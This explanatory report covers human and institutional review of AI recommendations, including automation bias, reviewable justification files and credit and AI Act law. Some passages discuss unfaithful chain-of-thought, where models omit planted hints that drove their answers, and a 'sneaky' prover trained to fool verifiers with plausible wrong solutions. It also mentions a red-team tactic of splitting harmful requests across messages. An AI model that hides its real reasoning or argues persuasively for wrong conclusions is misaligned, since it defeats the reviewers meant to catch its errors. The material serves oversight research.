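# Institutional review of AI recommendations: adversarial analysis and the duty to justify

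## What is institutional review of AI recommendations, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Institutional review of AI recommendations means checking what an AI system proposes, under standing rules, before an organisation acts on it. Hospitals use AI systems to flag suspicious scans, welfare agencies use them to identify suspected fraud, and judges in many American courts see a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. A person usually makes the final decision formally, but most research suggests that people in this role do not reliably catch the system's mistakes. Institutional review is meant to catch more of them by requiring reasons that people can check and by asking experts to try to show that the recommendation is wrong.

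A recommendation here is an AI output that proposes a decision or conclusion which a person or body may accept, change or reject. For example, software makes a recommendation when it advises a bank officer to block a payment, but not when it blocks the payment itself. Review is institutional when rules set in advance who checks the recommendation, what standard they apply, what power they have and what record is kept. A doctor who chooses to look twice at an odd result is being careful, but this is not institutional review because no rule ensures it will happen again.

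The organisation demands a justification, which is checkable evidence and argument that the recommendation is right. An explanation, by contrast, describes how the system reached its output, and it can be accurate even when the output is wrong. Adversarial analysis is the deliberate search for the strongest reasons to think a recommendation is wrong, and the people who do it are called a red team.

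In AI safety, "red team" usually refers to people who probe a model with hostile prompts to make it misbehave. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term this way when it describes testers who spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages. In this report, a red team attacks a recommendation and the reasoning behind it. The model may be wrong about the case even when it is working as its makers intended.

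### An invented example: the vaccine batch

Suppose that over three weeks, 14 people in one region develop a high fever and faint within a day of vaccination. The national health ministry runs an AI system that compares reports of adverse reactions with clinic and delivery records. The system recommends withdrawing batch 417 as the cause of the cluster. A full review of that recommendation has five stages.

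1. The AI system submits its recommendation with reasons. Eleven of the 14 patients received batch 417, and a delivery record shows that a refrigerated van carrying the batch broke down for four hours.
2. The ministry's rules select the case for review. The system produces hundreds of recommendations a month, most of them minor requests for more detail about a single report, and staff check only a sample of those. Any recommendation to stop using a vaccine goes to full review.
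3. Experts attack the recommendation. The red team asks what share of the region's doses came from batch 417, and the answer is about 80%. Even if the batch were harmless, then, one would expect about 11 of the 14 patients to have received it. The figure that looked damning is close to worthless as evidence. The broken-down van is still a real worry.
4. A named person decides and answers the objections. The ministry's head of vaccine safety suspends the batch for ten days and orders laboratory tests on stored vials. She writes down that she accepts the point about dose numbers, and why the van justifies a pause anyway.
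5. The ministry records the outcome and later compares it with events. The record holds the recommendation, the objections, the decision, and the test results that would show the decision to have been a mistake. When the results arrive, someone goes back and looks.

The last stage is easy to skip, and doing it well is hard. If the ministry had withdrawn the batch on the first day and the fevers had then stopped, most people would have credited the system, even though such a cluster can end on its own.

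### Why one person in the loop is a weak safeguard

Most organisations that want a check on an AI system use a much simpler method than institutional review. They put a "human in the loop", requiring an individual to take part in each decision. At the invented ministry, an official would see "withdraw batch 417", read that 11 of 14 patients received it, and press a button to approve.

This arrangement is prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People miss signs of a problem or assume that the system knows better, and a general preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission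 errors. The ministry official makes an omission error by overlooking a bad batch because the system raised no alarm, and a commission error by withdrawing a harmless batch on the system's advice although the dose numbers are in another file. More generally, over-reliance means accepting wrong AI advice when one would have done better alone.

Telling people about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach, requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the focus on awareness for not dealing adequately with design and context as causes. The criticism fits the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the size and persistence of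 the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who has to account for the result. An institution can change all three, but it can't do much about people's liking for shortcuts.

Another trouble is that nobody may have settled what the person is there to do. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers fall into what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after an old engineering shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lawmaker sees a weakness in the algorithm, recalls that humans are strong on that point, and adds a human, as if the strengths would simply add up. They often don't, because working with the machine changes what the human does. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a human in the loop may have:

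- correcting the system, whether by catching plain errors, adjusting for circumstances that it left out, or countering bias;
- taking over when the system breaks down, or stopping it in an emergency;
- giving reasons for the decision, so that the people it affects can accept or contest it;
- protecting the dignity of those people, on the view that a machine alone should not decide about them;
- carrying the liability or the blame;
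- standing as proof that someone has done something about the risks of automation;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a human job in existence;
- linking the system to its users, as a clerk does who types in the answers and reads out the result.

These jobs call for different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to give reasons needs insight into the system's output but no power over it, and someone who is there to take the blame may need only to be present, with no power at all. A rule that "a medical officer must approve every withdrawal" is compatible with all three jobs. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently there mainly to signal that someone has done something.

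Institutional review is mainly meant to correct errors. It also involves giving reasons and taking responsibility, which is why stage four requires a named person to answer the objections. But not every human in the loop should be judged by the errors they catch, since some rules require a person for other purposes and accept a loss of accuracy.

A person who oversees an automated system may also be blamed for its failures. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues recount that the ship's new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the crew's knowledge. The text showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy found the captain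 at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who absorbs the blame for a crash and so protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or installed it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say the most critical danger is that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) notes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and concludes that institutions should build in distrust of the overseers too.

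### Green's objection

Green argues that weak oversight does harm, which suggests that better reviewers are not a sufficient remedy. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

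He finds fault with each approach. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. People already have discretion in most high-stakes settings, but they tend to use it in the wrong cases. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London made the opposite mistake with a live facial recognition system, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" oversight.

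Green's second and more serious charge is that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it lets an agency adopt a system that it could not otherwise defend, and later blame the staff. His example is Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. It is hard to see how anyone could have defended using such a system without a detective to check its matches.

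Green would put the burden of proof on agencies, presuming that human oversight does not work until an agency shows that it does. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it and decide better with it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, and then practitioners. The agency would publish its case, and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. After adopting the algorithm, it would monitor how staff respond to it.

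This proposal concerns the adoption of a system, while the review of batch 417 concerns a single recommendation from a system already in use. An institution could do both, and Green's first step seems a sensible precondition for reviewing individual recommendations, because a ministry should not rely on its experts to catch the system's errors if it has never tested whether they can.

### The case for review that can be tested

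Green calls it an open empirical question how much improved oversight can achieve. He considers it promising to have people make a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He also reports an exception to the discouraging pattern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that, with no human involved, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and began to seize their wages and tax refunds if they didn't answer. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The gap isn't a reliable measure of the effect of review, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. But it is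 some evidence against the view that a reviewer adds nothing.

The reply to Green is that review is worth having where an institution can test it. Kasneci and Kasneci call oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement, and they propose ways to detect it. They would check whether reviewers have the necessary expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection. They would also track how long reviewers spend on a case, how often they override the system, and how many seeded errors (known mistakes planted among the real cases) they catch. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it does not show that institutions that run these tests make better decisions. The tests do give an institution a way to find out that its review is failing before a disaster reveals it. Counting approvals would not do this,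 because a reviewer who accepts nearly everything may be reviewing a very good system or may have stopped reading the cases.

The reply leaves part of Green's argument unanswered. He argues that even perfect oversight would leave some systems unjust, and that catching errors well could make such systems harder to oppose. A critic who thinks the police should not scan faces in the street will not be satisfied by accurate matches. An institution can use review to check whether a recommendation is sound, but the question of whether to ask a machine for such recommendations at all needs another forum.

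For review to improve accuracy, reviewers must be able to find errors, and finding them must be able to change the decision. Gaube and colleagues give a similar account, in which successful error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Because both conditions must hold, weaknesses in each compound. If reviewers notice half of the wrong recommendations, and the decision changes in half of those cases, three-quarters of the wrong recommendations still go through. Reviewers may also overturn some correct ones.

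In the hypothetical ministry, the red team needs the dose numbers to find the flaw in the case against batch 417. It also needs to find the flaw before the minister announces the withdrawal on the news, because after that the batch will be withdrawn anyway.

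## What must an AI system supply so that people can judge its recommendation?

The red team at the invented health ministry could challenge the case against batch 417 because the AI system had given specific reasons. Anyone with the clinic records can check whether 11 of the 14 patients received that batch. If the system had supplied only a risk score, the experts would have had to investigate the cluster from scratch. A rule that the system "must give reasons" doesn't guarantee reasons this specific, because people use the word "reasons" for at least four different things.

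### Four things that people call reasons

People often expect an AI system to supply an explanation, meaning an account of how its internal process led to the recommendation. A bank's model might list the features that weighed most in refusing a loan. A language model can show its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it generates before its answer.

A reviewer can read a model's account of its reasoning but usually can't check it. Researchers test these accounts by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that some authority favours one answer, and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports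 that when a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question in different runs, its reasoning steps were still 96% as similar as in runs that agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites tests in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But a model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor, so a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

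Evidence that the conclusion is true is different, and a reviewer can check it if they have access to the sources and know the subject. The clinic records are evidence of this kind, and they would be just as good if the system had picked batch 417 by a process nobody understands.

People may also mean a record of the system's data and validation: what its makers trained it on, how they tested it, and how often it was wrong on which kinds of case. Reviewers can use this record to judge how far to trust the system on cases like the one before them. They can check it by running the system on past cases with known answers, or by asking someone who has done so for the results. The record can't show whether a particular recommendation is right. If a system is right about 95% of clusters, it is wrong about one in 20, and the record doesn't identify which one. It can show that a case is unlike any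 the system was tested on, which is a good reason to examine that case more closely.

Finally, a reason can be a statement of what would have changed the result, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more". Such a statement identifies what the output depends on, and anyone who can rerun the system can check it. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version of this test for chains of thought, which involves identifying the factors that the model's reasoning treated as decisive, altering them in a new prompt, and checking whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. The ministry could delete the van's breakdown from the input and run the system again. If the recommendation stayed the same, the breakdown probably had little effect on it. But this would only be a finding about the software, since four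 warm hours may have spoiled the vaccine whether or not they affected the recommendation.

### Fok and Weld's argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, an AI system's explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld use "explanation" for anything the system shows alongside its recommendation, including evidence. An explanation needn't make checking complete, as long as it makes checking easy enough.

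Their main example is a maze. If an AI system claims only that a path exists from the entrance to the exit, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds, accept it if it works, and solve the maze only if the path runs through a wall. The person and the system together can then do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance, even if the system is less accurate than the person on average. The same asymmetry appears in computer science, where some problems have solutions that take very long to find but little time to check.

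A system might rate film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that influenced it most. Fok and Weld give the example of a review that praises the special effects at length and ends by calling the film terrible. The system rates it positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the system, but they make the mistake look reasonable. To discover the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, as they would have without the system.

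Fok and Weld tabulate 29 published results on people making decisions with AI explanations. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI system's recommendation, and in all five the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI system alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

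Whether an explanation faithfully describes the model's process therefore matters less than one might expect. People often solve a problem by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, but others can still check the argument, as mathematicians check a colleague's proof. Fok and Weld limit this claim to isolated decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may well help people debug a model, audit it, or learn over time where it tends to fail. Such explanations are therefore useful to an institution mostly when it is deciding whether to adopt or keep a system, whereas the reviewer of batch 417 needs evidence to judge a single decision.

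### The contents of a reviewable file

A reviewable file presents the evidence so that someone can challenge it without first having to reconstruct the argument. It needs seven items. The right-hand column shows how the invented ministry's system might have filled them in on the first day, before the red team saw the case.

| Item | Entry for batch 417 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | A fault in batch 417 caused most of the 14 reactions. Proposed action: withdraw all remaining doses. |
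| Evidence, linked to its source | Eleven of the 14 patients received batch 417 (link to each clinic record). The refrigerated van carrying it broke down for four hours (link to the delivery record). |
| Assumptions | Four hours in a broken-down van can spoil this vaccine. Clinics recorded batch numbers correctly. |
| Alternatives rejected, and why | Coincidence: rejected because 11 of 14 is a large majority. An unrelated infection: rejected because every patient fell ill within a day of vaccination. |
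| Stated confidence | Likely, meaning a probability of 55–80%. The basis is thin: one count and one delivery record. |
| Missing information | Batch 417's share of all doses given in the region. The temperature inside the van. Laboratory tests on stored vials. |
| Findings that would reverse the recommendation | Batch 417 made up about the same share of the region's doses as of the patients' doses, and stored vials pass laboratory tests. |

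Someone who knows nothing about vaccines can now see the weakness. The system rejected coincidence because 11 of 14 is a large majority, but it also listed as missing the one number needed to tell whether that majority is surprising. The red team supplies that number in its objection that the batch made up about 80% of the region's doses.

Separating the claim from the proposed action is useful for a similar reason. A reviewer may accept that the batch is suspect and still think withdrawal is the wrong response. The ministry's head of vaccine safety took roughly this view when she suspended the batch for ten days.

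A system that overlooks the dose share when it analyses the cluster may also overlook it when it lists what is missing. The ministry can partly address this by requiring answers to certain questions every time, so that every recommendation about a cluster must state the suspect product's share of all doses. Language models also tend to fill in any field they are given, so the "alternatives rejected" field may contain two weak alternatives that no expert would have proposed. Reviewers should treat such a list as if the field had been left blank.

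### A precedent in intelligence analysis

Like the ministry's system, intelligence analysts write for officials who have to act on a conclusion and can't redo the work. After the mistaken American assessments of Iraq's weapons, a government commission reviewed the intelligence agencies. In a chapter titled *Analysis*, it reported that analysts found it difficult to state their assumptions up front, explain their logic, and tell policymakers what they did not know. The reviewable file has separate entries for assumptions and missing information.

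The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for such writing in Directive 203. The agencies' public page on the *IC Analytic Standards* dates them to 2007, with a revision in 2015 and a fresh approval in June 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, lists nine standards of "tradecraft". Six of them carry over to AI recommendations with little change:

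- describe the quality and credibility of the sources, including their age, their completeness and the possibility of deception;
- express uncertainty, and explain what causes it;
- separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and say what follows if an assumption is false;
- assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and name signs that would make them more or less likely;
- argue clearly, and acknowledge significant evidence on the other side;
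- say whether the judgement changes an earlier one, and what new information or reasoning led to the change.

The seven-item file doesn't include the last of these, and the ministry would benefit from adding it. If the system cleared batch 417 a week ago, the reviewers need to know what has changed since then.

The directive requires "likely" to mean a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95%, and "unlikely" 20–45%. Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for the judgement, and may not put both in the same sentence. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is about even, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same figure with almost no basis. A reviewer should treat these two people differently, but can't tell them apart if all they report is "50%".

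The other three standards help a reviewer less. They require relevance to the customer, effective visuals and accurate judgements, and nobody can confirm accuracy from the text alone. ODNI also wants analysts to be aware of their own assumptions, but the assumptions a language model lists may have had no influence on its output. Reviewers can still use the list if they treat it as the premises the argument needs rather than as a report of what influenced the model.

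ODNI rates intelligence products against the standards in Directive 203, but *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the ratings are reliable or valid, and whether the standards are defined well enough. Institutions therefore shouldn't treat the directive as a proven method. If trained raters struggle to tell whether a document meets a standard, a file with every heading filled in isn't necessarily a good one.

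### Verifying quotations before writing the answer

The link from a statement to its source is the most mechanical part of the file, and software can do much of the checking. But language models sometimes invent quotations. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool that guards against this for the Los Angeles court that handles debt cases. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for judgment by default, and court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The tool checks each requirement in four steps.

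1. It searches the filings and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
2. A language model extracts the quotations and tables needed to judge the requirement.
3. Ordinary matching software looks for each extract in the original filing. It replaces the model's version with text copied directly from the file, and discards anything it can't find.
4. The language model receives the surviving extracts and writes its answer, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

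The reviewer then sees the quotation beside the recommendation and can open the page it came from. In a trial of the tool, law students who used it were faster and more accurate than those who did not.

The order in which a model chooses evidence and writes its answer matters, because a model that writes first and looks for support afterwards can usually find a passage that sounds roughly right. Worledge and colleagues cite work by Slobodkin and colleagues in which choosing the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims than producing the answer and citations together.

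A verified quotation shows only that certain words are in the file. In one of the tool's examples, the quoted complaint gives the date of the debtor's last payment. The quotation shows that the creditor alleged a date, which is one of the legal requirements. Another is that evidence in a sworn declaration supports that date, and the creditor's own allegation can't satisfy it. The tool also doesn't show the reviewer what was on the pages it failed to retrieve. At the ministry, 11 accurate quotations from 11 clinic records would pass every step, but the inference from them would still be bad.

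### Training a model so that a weaker checker can follow it

Inferences are harder to check mechanically, so researchers have tried to train models to argue in a way that others can follow. The best-known attempt is by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers. The answers stayed right, but the solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. They then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

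The proposed remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier. Write *v*(*x*, *z*) for the verifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, that solution *z* to problem *x* is correct. Perfect checkability needs two properties:

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, the helpful prover's solution *z* is correct and *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem *x*, if any prover of the same kind offers an incorrect solution *z*, then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0.

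Real models only approximate these. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier in rounds, using problems with known answers. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training then rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct in the prover's "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so that the same trick would stop working.

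One of OpenAI's examples shows how the tricks developed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution is correct until the last line, which multiplies five by nine and gets 36. A later one works out Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is correct, but it translates the problem wrongly, making Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three.

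Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations, and they were correct considerably more often. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot that may have been flawed. The researchers were surprised that solutions a small model could follow were also easier for people to follow. The method worked when the verifier was built with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but not when it was built with a ten-thousandth or was as large as the prover.

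*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable model got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and suspected that splitting the work between two models could avoid it. Kim and Lee did this by training a solver only for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method scored 22.3%. All the scores are low because the models were small and old.

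This is promising for accuracy, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so nobody knows whether reviewers would catch more errors in the translated solutions. The split also means that when the solver is wrong, the translator has to keep the wrong answer and justify it, so catching the error depends entirely on the verifier. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points to another risk, that reasoning can be coherent from one step to the next and still skip a critical step that only a strong model could fill in.

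The harder obstacle for an institution is that the training needs problems with known answers. Grade-school mathematics has plenty, but few past vaccine clusters have a cause that is known for certain. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training on varied subjects might carry over to subjects without known answers, but they trained on a single set of problems and did not test this.

### Formal proof

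For some claims, an AI system can supply something much stronger, a proof that software can check. The proof's author writes the claim and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. The checker can be small and simple even when the proof is enormous, and it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a person, an honest machine or a deceptive one. This is very close to the soundness that prover-verifier training only approximates.

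People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. A proof assistant would have accepted the arithmetic in the sneaky solution that makes Shawna's father 75, because 3 × 5 is 15 and 5 × 15 is 75. Or suppose a hospital wants proof that its infusion pumps can't exceed the safe dose of a drug. The formal statement caps the dose per infusion, but the doctors meant the dose per day. The proof is valid, yet a patient who has six infusions in a day can still get an overdose. A statement can even be true only because it applies to nothing. Any claim is true of every number that is both above five and below three, because there are no such numbers, so a slip in a definition can make a theorem easy to prove and worthless.

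With a formal proof, the reviewer therefore checks the statement and its definitions instead of the argument. This is usually worthwhile, since the statement may fill a page and the proof thousands of lines, but it requires someone who can read the formal language and also knows the subject, in AI-written mathematics as much as in a hospital. Formal proof would do little for batch 417. Software could confirm that a harmless batch with 80% of the doses should account for about 11 of 14 patients, if nothing else links the batch to the people who fell ill, but it couldn't confirm that the dose records are right.

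### Judgements that resist checking

Fok and Weld think that most real decisions are unlike the maze. For example, whether a defendant will be arrested again depends partly on events that neither the judge nor the model can see, so no document in the file can verify the forecast. Even the outcome doesn't fully settle whether relying on the advice was reasonable. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. The same advice is right once and wrong once, although the bank officer who followed it acted the same way both times. Fok and Weld conclude that it is better to ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right. Reviewers of forecasts therefore have to rely largely on the system's validation record, where in other cases they could use evidence. They can check whether about 70% of the events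 that the system rated 70% likely happened.

Some judgements are hard to put into words. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify to others.

Claims that one option is the best are also difficult to check, and most recommendations contain one. Fok and Weld vary the maze so that it has three exits and the system must name the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit no longer helps much, because the reviewer can't see that the other two paths are longer. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they haven't tested this. Similarly, "Withdraw batch 417" implies that withdrawal is better than a ten-day suspension or doing nothing. A file that details the case for withdrawal but dismisses the alternatives in a line gives the reviewer little help in comparing them.

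Value trade-offs are the hardest to check. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychologists who study group decisions. In an "intellective" task, such as a mathematical puzzle, one member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. A "judgmental" task has no demonstrable answer, and the group succeeds by reaching agreement. The ministry faces both. The laboratory can test whether the warm van spoiled the vaccine. Deciding whether to withdraw batch 417 also requires judgment, because the batch makes up 80% of the region's doses. Withdrawing it would leave most people there without a vaccine for a while, and some of them may catch the disease. The system can estimate how many, but no clinic record shows how many infections are worth risking to prevent one more fever. The file should leave that figure blank for the head of vaccine safety to fill in.

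## Where do laws already require reasons and human review?

An organisation may choose to demand checkable reasons to make better decisions, but some laws require reasons. American lenders have had to explain refusals to applicants since the 1970s. The European Union's highest court has extended a similar duty to the firms that compute credit scores, and Canadian federal departments must explain decisions that software helped them make. These duties differ a good deal in who receives the reasons and whether anyone checks their quality. As of October 2026, some of the most ambitious duties, which are in the EU's AI Act, have not yet taken effect.

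### Refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to do this. The stated reasons must be the principal ones the lender actually used, and the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score. But the reasons needn't be very informative. The official commentary on the regulation lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

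No one at the bank has to review the case again, so in practice that is left to the applicant, who may notice that the lender used the wrong address or someone else's debt. Regulators can act against a lender that breaks the rule, and an individual can sue for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

Machine learning makes the duty to give reasons harder to meet, because a model with hundreds of inputs doesn't output the principal reasons for its decisions. Lenders calculate them afterwards. Different methods can rank the inputs differently, so two lenders with the same model might send the same applicant different reasons.

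The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules under the Act, addressed the problem in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said lenders had to give specific principal reasons even when they used AI, according to the law firm Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025). In the second, issued in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if it wasn't the real reason.

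The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted the law, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) notes that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone still owes that person specific reasons. The bureau is less likely to enforce that duty, having announced that it did not intend to prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders have to do.

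### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

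The word "solely" makes it easy to evade the rule in the way Green describes. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in its December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

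The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, nobody could explain it to the applicant, since SCHUFA would not have to and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had computed the score. So a score still falls under Article 22 when a loan officer signs off on the decision but nearly always follows the score. It is unclear how often officers must depart from the score before the lender no longer draws "strongly" on it, and national courts will have to settle this case by case.

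In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the customer couldn't use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

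Authorities can fine a firm that ignores these rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the person can claim compensation. The Court's test is whether the explanation is true and understandable, so a firm could pass it with a procedure that predicts repayment badly if it described the procedure honestly.

### The AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, policing, asylum and credit scoring. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaches can reach €15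 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If two officers would each wrongly confirm one false match in three, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in nine. The second check adds almost nothing if the same resemblance fools them both. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where most of these systems will probably be used.

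Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. It doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision reviewed or changed, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

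The Act is less concrete about automation bias. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the drafting history barely explains why. An opinion by the European Parliament had cited experiments and called for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to overcome the bias. The final article requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

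Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The duty also falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer, who controls much else that causes the bias, including workload and the working environment. A provider that tries too hard to counter the bias may also teach overseers to distrust good recommendations. The overseers' mistakes would then harm both the deployer and the people wrongly refused.

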